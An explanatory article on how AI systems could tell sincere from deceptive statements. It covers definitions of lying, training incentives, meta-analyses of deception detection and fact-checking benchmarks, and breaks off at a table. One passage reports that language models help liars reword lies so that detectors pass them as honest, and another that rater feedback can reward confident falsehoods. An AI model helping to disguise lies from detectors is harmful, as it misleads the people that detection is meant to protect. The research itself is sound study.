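# How an AI system could tell truthful statements from deliberate falsehoods when people lie persuasively

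## What separates a lie from a mistake, and what would a machine have to detect?

Lie and falsehood detection is the study of how to tell, from what someone says or writes, whether a claim is true and whether the speaker believes it. Psychologists, linguists, journalists and computer scientists all work on it. Language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text, have given the subject a new use. Companies build chatbots from these models, and people now ask the chatbots about medicines, elections and the news. The models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of lying, some of it skilful. Whether such a model could tell true statements from deliberate falsehoods depends first on what counts as each.

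In April 1994 William Campbell, chief executive of the cigarette maker Philip Morris USA, told a subcommittee of the US Congress under oath that "cigarette smoking is not addictive". The transcript appears in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. Research on nicotine and on smokers who try to stop shows that the claim is false, but it has no bearing on whether Campbell believed it. To find that out, an investigator would need to know what he had read, what his scientists had told him and how he talked in private. The *veracity* of a claim is whether it is true, and the speaker's *sincerity* is whether he believes it, true or not.

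In the tobacco case, people argued far longer over whether the executives believed their statements than over whether the statements were true. Seven executives swore at the hearing that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, so their testimony was about their own beliefs. Almost at once, leaked documents suggested that top executives of one company, Brown & Williamson, had known by the early 1960s that it was addictive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, dropped it after five years with one misdemeanor conviction, of a small Californian company, and filed a civil fraud suit instead, as the same newspaper reported in *Cigarette Makers Denounce Suit as Official Hypocrisy* (1999). By then several tobacco chiefs had conceded the facts. *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You*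 (Nautilus, 2026) recounts a 1998 hearing at which they answered yes, under oath, when asked whether nicotine is addictive.

In the civil suit, Judge Gladys Kessler cited internal documents in ruling that the industry had known nicotine was addictive while publicly denying it (CNNMoney, 2006). RJR (2010), the maker of Winston cigarettes, still argued in a petition to the Supreme Court that nobody had alleged or found that any individual "said anything they believed to be false". The Court declined to hear the case. The argument was self-serving, but it points to a real difficulty, because an organisation can know something that its spokesman does not. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical spokesperson who believes a claim that her colleagues know is false, and repeats it. One might say that the company has lied even though she has not.

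### True or false, believed or disbelieved

A statement can be true or false, and the speaker can be sincere or insincere, which gives four combinations. A zoologist who says that camels store fat in their humps says something true and believes it. A parent who believes that swallowing watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and warns a child about it, is making an honest mistake. An older brother who knows better but gives the same warning to keep the melon for himself is lying.

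The remaining combination is a true statement that its speaker believes is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), takes its example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". Fascist guards in the Spanish Civil War interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tries to deceive the guards by telling them Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and they arrest him.

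*Truthful AI* puts the relation between the two properties in logical form. Its definitions concern AI systems, but they fit any speaker. For every statement S:

- a speaker is *honest* if stating S implies believing S;
- a speaker is *undeluded* if believing S implies that S is true;
- a speaker is *truthful* if stating S implies that S is true.

Honesty guarantees true statements only when the speaker's beliefs are also true. A perfect lie detector could therefore establish facts about the world only to the extent that the beliefs of the people it tested were accurate. Someone who sincerely believes the earth is flat would pass the test when saying so.

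Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024) point out in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* that fact-checking datasets leave out what the author believed, and deception datasets leave out whether the claim was true. A program trained on either kind may learn a mixture of truth and belief without anyone noticing. To separate the two, the researchers asked 164 people to write persuasive German texts, each in favour of one of 30 set statements ("Convince me that eating watermelon seeds will cause indigestion"), and afterwards asked the writers what they believed. They collected 1,031 texts, 643 of which contradicted the writer's own belief. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024) counts 19 of the 30 statements as true and 11 as false.

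The design separates the two properties, though its "deceptive" label only loosely matches lying. The writers argued as instructed and had nothing to gain from fooling anyone. The label also covers people who marked the midpoint of the five-point belief scale, and so may have had no firm view. Writing a persuasive case can also change the writer's mind, so a belief recorded only at the end may differ from the one the writer started with. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) presents later German and English texts whose writers stated their belief both before and after writing.

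### Lies, misleading truths and bullshit

Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement can turn out to be true. In Sartre's story "The Wall", the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta lies when he tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, because he believes the comrade is somewhere else, though the comrade is in fact there. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it.

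Philosophers dispute nearly every part of the traditional definition. Some hold that a lie must also be false, in which case Ibbieta did not lie. Others drop the intention to deceive, because they think a frightened witness who gives false testimony that he expects nobody to believe is still lying. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Thomas Carson looks for what the reasonable definitions share and settles on insincerity, meaning that the speaker believes the statement false, or at least does not believe it true. The second condition would include the undecided writers of the German texts. The traditional definition is the most useful for detection because it makes lying depend only on the speaker's state of mind and treats the truth of the claim as a separate question. An *error*, by contrast, is a false statement that its speaker believes.

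People can also deceive without saying anything they believe is false. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering, or misleading with a truth. Campbell did something close to this in his testimony when he cited the US Surgeon General's 1988 report to say that more than 40 million people had quit smoking, 90 percent of them without outside help. He did not mention the report's central conclusion that cigarettes are addictive.

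In *On bullshit*, Frankfurt (1988) used the word "bullshit" for a further category, speech whose author does not care whether it is true. His example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think he is a patriot and is not trying to deceive them about American history. A liar must at least think he knows the truth in order to steer people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't need to, and what he says may even be correct.

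Frankfurt first treated lying and bullshitting as distinct but later accepted that they overlap, since an advertiser can know the truth about a product and still be indifferent to that truth. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, propose telling them apart by whether the speaker would have said the same thing, for the same reason, whether or not she believed it. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at this time of year, which she doesn't believe. She would have said it to make the sale even if she did believe it, so she is both lying and bullshitting. Jerry invents a dinner with his mother to escape an invitation. If the dinner had been real, he would have mentioned it because it was real, so he is only lying. The test is hard to apply, even to a friend, because it depends on what the speaker's motives would have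 been in a situation that never arose.

These distinctions determine what different instruments could find. The table shows what each would find if it worked perfectly. A fact-checker compares claims with the world, a lie detector compares them with the speaker's beliefs, and a source rating measures *source reliability*, which is how often a source's past claims turned out to be true.

| | Fact-checker | Lie detector | Source rating |
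|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Catches it | Passes it | Warns if the source is often wrong |
| Lie that is false | Catches the falsehood, not the intent | Catches it | Warns only if the source has a bad record |
| Lie that turns out true | Passes it | Catches it | Counts it in the source's favour |
| Misleading truth | Passes it, unless it also checks what the words imply | Passes the sentence, though not the intent behind it | Counts it in the source's favour |
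| Bullshit | Catches it when false | Finds nothing, unless the speaker also disbelieves it | Warns if the source is often wrong |

No column covers every row. A machine that had to report deliberate falsehoods, and only those, would need the first two instruments together. The lie detector is the weaker of the two, since unaided people do little better than guessing at detecting lies.

### What training rewards

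A language model has none of these instruments built in. Its developers train it in stages, and the first and largest is *pretraining*. The model processes a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls.

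Suppose the text includes Campbell's testimony. The model minimises its penalty by predicting "addictive" after "cigarette smoking is not", and by predicting the opposite when it reaches the Surgeon General's report. The formula doesn't account for which document was right. Truth can still help indirectly, because accurate descriptions of one world tend to fit together, but the model is rewarded for matching the text. Evans and colleagues observed the consequence in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which repeated popular misconceptions such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

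In the next stage, people rate the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. A second model typically learns to predict these ratings, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. Raters who know the subject and check the facts will favour true answers, and *Truthful AI* lists human feedback among the methods that could make models more truthful. But this training rewards whatever answers raters approve of, including confident falsehoods if the raters believe them.

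Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, chiefly in mathematics and programming, where they reward correct results directly, but few of the claims people lie about come with a known correct answer.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers score a detector against a *ground truth*, an independently established answer for each statement. *Accuracy* is the share of the detector's verdicts that match the ground truth. A *false alarm* occurs when a lie detector labels a sincere statement a lie, or a fact-checker labels a true statement false. The *base rate* is the share of statements in a given setting that are lies or falsehoods.

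Accuracy means little without the base rate, which is the share of statements that are lies. A program that called everything deceptive would be 62 percent accurate on the German texts of Velutharambath and colleagues. Where only one statement in twenty is a lie, a program could be 95 percent accurate by calling everything sincere, but it would detect no lies.

The remaining terms describe how a piece of evidence should change an opinion. The *prior* is the probability given to a claim before the evidence arrives, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is short:

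posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A hypothetical detector flags 80 percent of lies and 10 percent of sincere statements, so it is eight times as likely to flag a lie as a sincere statement (a likelihood ratio of 8). Among 1,000 statements of which 50 are lies, it flags 40 lies and 95 sincere statements, so a flagged statement has about a 30 percent chance of being a lie. If the detector had the same flagging rates on the German texts, where most items carry the deceptive label, 93 percent of its flags would be right. The same detector can therefore do very well in the laboratory and badly in ordinary life because the share of lies differs.

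The same arithmetic applies to bare assertion. Louise would have told Tom about the rain whether or not she believed it, so for a listener who knows this, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his opinion of Chicago's weather. Jerry's excuse is no better as evidence if he would have offered it with or without a real dinner, even though Stokke and Fallis classify him differently. Testimony can be evidence because many speakers would keep quiet, or say something else, if they thought the claim was false.

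An AI system can look beyond the assertion itself for several kinds of signal. The wording of a statement might contain signs of insincerity. Outside evidence bears on whether the statement is true, and so does the source's record, though only as an average over past claims. Debate between opponents may expose a falsehood that a single persuasive speaker would get past a judge. The model's internal activity may distinguish true statements from false ones even where its answers do not. Another proposal is to change the training by marking for the model the difference between someone having said something and it being true.

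## Can a lie be detected from its wording alone?

In the usual experiment on lie detection, researchers ask some people to lie and others to tell the truth, and then ask strangers to judge who is lying. Half of the statements are normally lies, so a judge who guesses will be right 50 percent of the time. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents reporting such experiments, with 24,483 judges in all. On average the judges were right 54 percent of the time. They recognised 61 percent of the honest statements and 47 percent of the lies.

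The judges had no training or equipment, did not know the speakers and could not check the facts. They could rely only on what the speaker said and how the speaker said it, and the delivery made little difference. In experiments that presented statements in more than one medium, judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard or watched the speaker, and better than those who watched without sound. A machine that receives only text is therefore missing less than one might expect.

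Experience does not seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, pooled 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. Confidence did not correlate with accuracy either.

A score of 54 percent reflects both how well someone can tell lies from honest statements and how readily they call something a lie. Bond and DePaulo found that studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they usually also accused more of the honest speakers, so they were no better at telling the two apart. Similarly, a change in how often a machine labels statements as lies can look like a change in its ability to detect them.

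### Why people lean towards belief

The judges in these experiments called about 56 percent of statements honest, although only half were. This is *truth bias*, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. The communication scholar Timothy Levine builds a general account of lying around this bias in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*. According to the theory, people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and they believe others unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, it does not occur to them that the speaker might be lying.

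Levine came to the idea through an experiment he published with Steven McCornack in 1990. They tried to make participants suspicious, but even the most suspicious group still leaned towards belief. He at first attributed this to lazy thinking. He now considers it sensible, because communication would break down without it and most people are honest most of the time. If one statement in twenty is a lie, for example, someone who believes everything would be right 95 percent of the time, while someone with the hit rates of Bond and DePaulo's judges would be right only about 60 percent of the time.

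The adaptive lie detector account is a rival to Levine's truth-default theory. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, describes it as the view that people judge whether someone is lying by a kind of Bayesian reasoning from whatever information they have. The two theories propose different mental processes but agree on many predictions about behaviour. Levine's theory also includes a claim that bears directly on machines, which is that watching for signs of lying, in words or manner, makes people worse at detecting it.

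### Three kinds of cue, and why they are weak

The best-known reason to expect a lie to show in its wording is that it may contain less detail than a true account. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued in 1981 that memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than memories of imagined events. Someone who ate at a restaurant last night should be able to say where they sat and what the people at the next table were arguing about. But liars rarely have to invent everything. A man who needs an alibi for Tuesday can describe the dinner he had on Monday and change only the day, so the other details all come from a real memory.

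The *verifiability approach* counts details that somebody could check, such as a named companion or a card payment, without actually checking them. Honest people want to clear themselves and so should offer these details, while liars should avoid them for fear of exposure. But many honest people have nothing checkable to offer, so the method will mistake someone who spent the evening at home alone for a liar.

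A third group of cues comes from mental effort. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and remember it. This effort should lead to shorter sentences and fewer words such as "but", "except" and "without", which draw distinctions that take thought. But writers can take their time, and *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* notes that the effect is stronger in speech than in writing. People using a second language give simpler, less detailed accounts even when they are honest. Bond and DePaulo add that some everyday lies are ready-made and take less effort than a strictly accurate answer.

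The wording of lies also varies by culture. Liars in individualistic societies tend to use "I" less, supposedly to distance themselves from the lie, but liars in collectivist societies use it more. A detector that treated infrequent use of "I" as suspicious would therefore flag truth-tellers more often than liars in collectivist societies.

Psychologists express the strength of a cue as a standardised difference, *g*. This is the gap between the average score of honest statements and the average score of lies, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and half of the statements are lies, the best rule is to draw a line midway between the two averages. The accuracy of that rule is

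accuracy = Φ(*g*/2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, use this formula to convert the results of earlier meta-analyses. Single cues measured by word-counting software have a *g* of 0.26, which gives 55.2 percent. Verifiable detail has a *g* of 0.49, which gives 59.7 percent. To reach 75 percent a cue would need a *g* of about 1.35.

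The table sets the estimates that Loconte and colleagues collect beside the figure for unaided judges.

| Method | Accuracy with equal numbers of lies and honest statements |
|---|---|
| Unaided human judgement | 54% |
| Single cues counted by software | 55% |
| Verifiable detail | 60% |
| Several cues combined well, in theory | up to 68% |
| Trained people scoring the content of a statement | 70% |
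| Interviews designed to make lying harder work | 71%, against 56% for standard interviews |

The better results depend on conditions that a machine reading the web does not have. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) also reports accuracy of around 70 percent for people who use evidence-based tools, but notes that these methods need a one-on-one interview or a trained person to score each transcript. The interviewers who reach 71 percent do so by changing what the speaker has to do, which is impossible with a text that already exists.

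Even the weak cues may depend on how researchers collect the lies. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* uses the German and English texts described earlier, whose labels depend on the writer's belief. It tested dozens of features, including word counts, pronouns, emotional words and readability, and found no statistically significant association with insincerity in either language. Four older English datasets did contain significant cues, but these were weak and inconsistent across datasets. For example, a score for "authentic" language was associated with honesty in two collections of opinions, but with lying in a collection of open-ended statements and another of people's plans for the week.

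One objection is that the belief-based texts are a hard and somewhat special case. They are persuasive arguments about general questions, such as the effects of eating watermelon seeds, so the writers had no personal memory to report or fake, and theories about remembered detail barely apply. But much online argument takes this form, so the result matters for a model trained on the web, even if it is less relevant to police interviews.

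### How an automated detector works

A machine can combine hundreds of weak cues at once, including some that no psychologist thought of. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers collect statements and label each as a lie or as honest. They may ask participants to describe a video truthfully or falsely, for instance, or assign them to write honest or dishonest opinions.
2. Software converts each statement into a list of numbers. The simplest method counts words in categories such as "sight" or "first person". Another counts every word. A newer one uses *embeddings*, lists of several hundred numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
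3. A learning procedure finds a rule that connects the numbers with the labels.
4. Researchers test the rule on statements that played no part in the training.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest learning procedures, shows what such a rule looks like. It multiplies each number *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability that the statement is a lie:

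*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

*p*(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Suppose a made-up detector has only one feature, the number of checkable details, with a weight of −0.5 and a constant of 1. A statement with no checkable details gets a *z* of 1 and a 73 percent probability of being a lie, while one with four gets a *z* of −1 and a 27 percent probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, with the correct label in place of the next word.

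More elaborate detectors start from a pretrained language model. Researchers either train it further on the labelled statements (*fine-tuning*) or ask it, without further training, whether the writer is lying (*prompting*).

The last step can be more or less demanding. In cross-validation, researchers divide one dataset into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. This prevents the detector from succeeding by memorising individual statements, but it can still learn peculiarities that run through the whole dataset. To check for this, researchers need to test it on statements that somebody else collected in another way.

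### What 25 years of detectors have achieved

Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports on detectors of this kind, covering 6,136 trained models. They searched seven databases in March 2025 and repeated the search in January 2026 to cover the rest of 2025, except in the ACM Digital Library, where the second search returned an implausible number of records. They excluded research on fake news and on lies told by AI systems. They could pool the accuracy of 3,653 models, tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 71.2 to 77.4), after adjustment to equal numbers of lies and honest statements.

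That is far better than the 54 percent that unaided people achieve, but the comparison is uncertain because the labels may be unreliable. Only 36 of the 289 reports used a clear and verifiable ground truth, from tasks in which researchers could check every statement, such as describing an object or taking part in a mock crime. In 110 reports, researchers told participants to lie or be honest and had to trust that they did so, though people asked to be honest sometimes include false details and people asked to lie often reuse true ones. In another 75, researchers inferred the labels, for example from court decisions or from the impressions of human raters. Impressions are especially unreliable because people judge lies only slightly better than chance.

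Accuracy also depends on how a study determines which statements are lies. Compared with detectors using verifiable statements, those using data from participants who were merely told to lie were 5.7 percentage points more accurate, and those using labels inferred from plausible evidence, such as verdicts, were 5.2 points less accurate. The setting mattered more, with detectors built on online experiments scoring 18.5 points higher than those built on offline ones, perhaps because online studies supply more training data.

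Researchers tested only 24 percent of the models on an independent dataset. Independent testing lowered the predicted accuracy by 4.7 points on average, and the loss can be much greater. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector trained on dishonest opinions fell to chance accuracy when judging dishonest statements about people's plans. The most important test for a general-purpose AI system is how well it works on unfamiliar data, because it has to judge lies of every kind and usually has no labelled examples from the same setting.

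Better language technology has brought little improvement. Replacing word categories with embeddings added 1.5 points. Fine-tuned models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, scored 3.5 points above simple statistical models like logistic regression. Large language models scored 1.2 points below the simple models, but only 12 reports in the pooled analysis tested them. Researchers mostly prompted them without training them on lies, while the competing models had that training. The result is therefore better evidence of how large language models perform without such training than of how well they could learn to detect lies.

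Loconte and colleagues propose that lie-detection accuracy has a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent, because approaches as different as human coders, special interviews and machine learning all end up in this range. This is some evidence for a ceiling, but an average over good and bad detectors is not an upper limit, and the approaches may agree partly because they rely on similar laboratory lies. The stronger evidence is that accuracy has hardly changed while language technology has improved enormously. If weak classifiers were limiting accuracy, better ones should have raised it more.

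The researchers blame the way the field collects its data. They want a single model, trained on deception datasets from many languages and settings, that others could adapt. Such a model might learn that the same cue can mean different things in a hotel review and in a courtroom. But it would learn nothing from texts like the belief-based arguments if those really contain no cues.

### When the detector learns something else

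About a quarter of the reports (74) used the same collections of hotel reviews. The researchers who assembled them took the genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write the fake ones. The fake reviews therefore differ from the genuine ones in source as well as honesty. A detector can score well by learning to distinguish TripAdvisor users' writing from Mechanical Turk workers' writing, without learning anything about lying.

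Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how much this matters. They recruited 1,169 people to review smartphones. Some owners wrote honest reviews, and others wrote the opposite of what they thought. People who did not own a given phone invented reviews of it. They also collected Amazon reviews of the same phones from verified buyers, then trained the same type of classifier on different pairings of these sets of reviews.

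| Fake reviews written by | Honest reviews written by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited owners | Recruited owners | 60–70% |
| Recruited non-owners | Recruited owners | 66–74% |
| Recruited owners | Amazon customers | 84–87% |
| Recruited non-owners | Amazon customers | 88% |

Only the first row isolates lying, and there the classifier did better on negative reviews than on positive ones. Its success in the last two rows comes mostly from differences in where the reviews came from. It did almost as well at separating honest reviews by recruited owners from Amazon reviews that were supposedly honest too. The recruited writers used more commas and were more likely to write the word "smartphone".

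Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake, since sellers have found ways around the verified-purchase label. That would make the last two rows less reliable but not the first, which involves no Amazon reviews. The experiment covers only one product and one classification method, so the exact size of the error in the hotel studies remains unknown. But it does show that an accuracy near 90 percent can come mostly from how researchers assembled the data.

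*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* found a similar contrast without mixing websites. A fine-tuned model scored close to 0.8 on an older collection of honest and dishonest opinions, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The same kind of model scored near 0.5 on the belief-based texts. The researchers suspect that stylistic patterns in the older data happen to match the labels.

### Asking a language model

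Chatbot users are more likely to ask a model whether a statement is honest than to train a classifier. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* tested this approach with several models available in 2024, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama. The prompt explained that the author might hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. With a simple version of the prompt, the models labelled most of the belief-based texts honest. Asking the models to reason step by step made smaller ones label more texts deceptive, but larger ones again leaned towards labelling texts honest. None of these changes clearly improved the models' ability to tell honest texts from deceptive ones.

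The models' explanations for their mistakes show that they often treated a factually correct text as honest and took personal opinions as a sign of sincerity. So they were partly judging whether the text was true, although they were instructed to judge whether the writer was sincere. An insincere writer who argues for a true claim will easily pass such a test.

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that newer models that produce a long chain of reasoning before answering are less truth-biased than other models, but still more truth-biased than people. Several advanced models of the time, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did well on honest statements and poorly on lies, as you would expect from a judge who believes nearly everyone.

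In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether psychological theories of lying could help language models detect lies. They used seven theories, including truth-default theory, the verifiability approach and an approach based on details and complications. They gave four models a summary of one theory at a time and asked for verdicts on 700 statements, roughly half of them lies. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. In half of the runs, the models also received six passages from the academic literature on the theory, which a search program had selected to fit the statement. The models gave 39,200 verdicts in all.

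The models were right 54.6 percent of the time, almost exactly the human average. Their accuracy was 54.5 percent with the passages and 54.6 percent without them, and it varied only from 50.9 to 58.8 percent between theories. The share of statements they judged honest varied much more. It was 32.2 percent with the verifiability approach and 88.1 percent with truth-default theory. The theories changed how readily the models judged statements honest but barely changed how well they told lies from truth, much as Bond and DePaulo had found for differences between groups of human judges.

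On one set of cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30 to 73 percent depending on the theory. Thirty percent is well below chance, which means the models were systematically wrong. Testing a single theory on a single dataset could therefore make the method look very good or very bad.

The study has some limits. Even the runs without retrieved passages included a summary of the theory, so they do not show how the models would have judged without any theory. Some of the theories concern faces, gestures or live conversation, so they could hardly do well on transcripts. Levine is also the author of truth-default theory, though he did not help build the theory-guided systems or calculate the results.

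The newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Sonnet was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to judge a statement truthful. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the stronger models released later in 2026, so how well they judge human lies is unknown. They may do better where a statement contradicts itself or known facts. Where honest and dishonest writers produce the same kinds of sentences, a stronger model would do no better, because the text would contain no information about who was lying.

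Liars can also change their wording once they know a detector is analyzing it. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that people were better at rewriting honest statements so that a detector classified them as lies, while a language model was better at making lies pass as honest. The second result is more worrying because a liar can now get that help from a chatbot almost for free. Rewording can also make a false factual claim more persuasive, which is a separate problem from hiding insincerity.

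### What 75 percent accuracy means in practice

Nearly all of these experiments use about as many lies as honest statements, but outside the laboratory lies are usually a small minority. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 75 percent of lies and 75 percent of honest statements, which is close to the average in the meta-analysis. It checks 2,000 statements, and 100 of them (5 percent) are lies.

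The detector flags 75 of the 100 lies. It also wrongly flags 475 of the 1,900 honest statements, or a quarter. Only 75 of its 550 flags, or about 14 percent, are correct. The odds rule gives the same answer. A flag is three times as likely for a lie as for an honest statement (0.75 / 0.25), and the prior odds of a lie are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 3 to 19.

Anyone who acted on every flag would accuse about six honest people for each liar, although *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* suggests that people do not always accept such accusations. The same detector's "honest" verdicts would be right 98 percent of the time, but 95 percent of the statements were honest to begin with.

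Unaided people would do worse. Bond and DePaulo's judges judged 47 percent of lies to be lies, but also 39 percent of honest statements, so their accusations have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If one statement in twenty were a lie, about 6 percent of their accusations would be correct, compared with 5 percent if they accused at random.

Existing detectors also adapt poorly to uneven data. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90 percent of the statements in a dataset belong to one class, the average detector is right 83.6 percent of the time, less than the 90 percent it would get by always choosing the larger class.

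A developer can reduce false alarms by having a detector flag only statements it rates as very likely to be lies, but the detector will then miss more lies. If 5 percent of statements are lies, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 19 for half of the accusations to be correct. To reach that ratio while catching three quarters of the lies, a detector would have to flag fewer than 4 percent of honest statements, compared with 25 percent in the example.

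## When can checking a claim against evidence settle it?

A fact-checker tests the claim rather than the speaker's sincerity, so it can work even when nothing in the wording reveals the lie. But its accuracy is limited by the evidence it can find.

The claim "US greenhouse gas emissions fell by 12 percent between 2007 and 2017" is a more specific version of a real statement by the US congressman Morgan Griffith, who said in November 2020 that the country had succeeded in reducing emissions in previous years but gave no dates. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) prints his statement beside evidence that emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, so the more specific claim is correct. But a speaker could choose 2007 as the start date to suggest a long decline, when US emissions peaked that year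 and in 2017 were still slightly above their level in 1990, the usual base year in climate agreements.

### From claim to verdict

An automated system first has to pick out a claim it can check. A speech might praise the country's climate record, predict that emissions will halve and state that they fell by 12 percent. Existing evidence could confirm or refute only the last of these. The system must also make the claim understandable on its own. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives the example "We have 21 million unemployed", which can't be checked until someone adds the country and the date. For the emissions claim, the system has to decide whether "emissions" means the gross total or the total minus the carbon that forests absorb.

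Next, the system splits the claim into questions. The two obvious ones are what emissions were in 2007 and what they were in 2017. To expose the trick, the system must also come up with its own questions about years the claim leaves out.

It then searches for answers by *retrieval*, which means fetching documents for a model to use. A common method first selects passages that share words with the question, giving rare words more weight, and then uses embeddings to find those closest in meaning. The query matters a great deal. Akhtar and colleagues report that searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 of 20 claims, while searching with questions written by a model found it for 9, and with questions written by people for 16. The sample is tiny, but the order is plausible, since a search for the emissions claim itself will mostly find pages about the fall since 2007.

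The model then assesses the passages together. It has to calculate the fall, which is 899 million tonnes, or 12 percent, and account for the 1990 figure, which changes how the evidence should be read. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy also depends partly on how the prompt organises the evidence.

Finally, the system gives a verdict and its reasons. AVeriTeC, the dataset that includes Griffith's statement, has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last label covers true claims that mislead by leaving out important context, so it fits the emissions claim. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer scheme that scores truth and context separately, each from −1 to +1, and the worst score decides the overall rating. The emissions claim would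 score close to +1 for truth but below zero for context.

The people who labelled Griffith's original statement also chose cherry-picking, but their case was weaker. They cited an estimated 3.4 percent rise in 2018, which covered only carbon dioxide, while their other figures covered all greenhouse gases. They asked no questions about the years before 2007. Another careful checker might have called the statement supported.

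### From invented claims to real ones

Much of the early research used FEVER, a 2018 dataset. Its creators wrote claims based on Wikipedia, such as "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", and made false ones by altering true sentences. A system could check these claims by looking for the relevant sentence in Wikipedia. People who set out to mislead the public rarely make claims that are so easy to check.

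AVeriTeC replaced these invented claims with 4,568 real ones that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, one annotator wrote questions, answered them from the web and chose a verdict. A second annotator chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the verdicts still differed after another round with new annotators, the researchers dropped the claim. Annotators could not use the original fact-check as evidence, and their search tool was meant to exclude pages newer than the claim.

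In the contests built on this dataset, a correct verdict counts only if the system also found adequate evidence. Since 2025 the organisers have used a language model to break the annotators' evidence into single facts and calculate

recall = reference facts that the system's evidence supports / all reference facts

A verdict earns credit only if recall is above 0.5. Suppose the reference evidence for Griffith's statement consists of three facts, about 2007, 2017 and 2018. A system that found the first two would pass with a recall of 0.67, although it had missed the only fact that justified the label. A system that found the figures for 1990 and 2017 would fail with 0.33, even though its evidence supported a better argument. The scores therefore measure agreement with one set of annotators as well as skill. When people rated the coverage of a sample of the evidence, their ratings had a correlation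 of only about 0.4 with the automatic scores. For the word-matching method used in 2024, the correlation was near zero.

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest's 2024 winner scored 63 percent. The 2025 winner scored 33 percent, but the two scores can't be compared directly because the organisers had changed the scoring and the claims, and now limited each system to a single graphics processor and one minute per claim. A successor contest in 2026 used claims that combine text and images. Its winner scored 55 percent with a lower evidence threshold of 0.3, as Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*.

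Scores are higher when only the verdict counts. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists an accuracy of 75 percent on AVeriTeC's development set for HerO, the runner-up in the 2024 contest. But always answering "refuted" would score 61 percent.

VeriTaS avoids this problem by including equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable claims, and its creators add new claims every quarter. The table shows how often some of the models they tested put claims from the first quarter of 2026 in the correct band (acceptable, uncertain or unacceptable).

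| Model | From memory alone | With web search |
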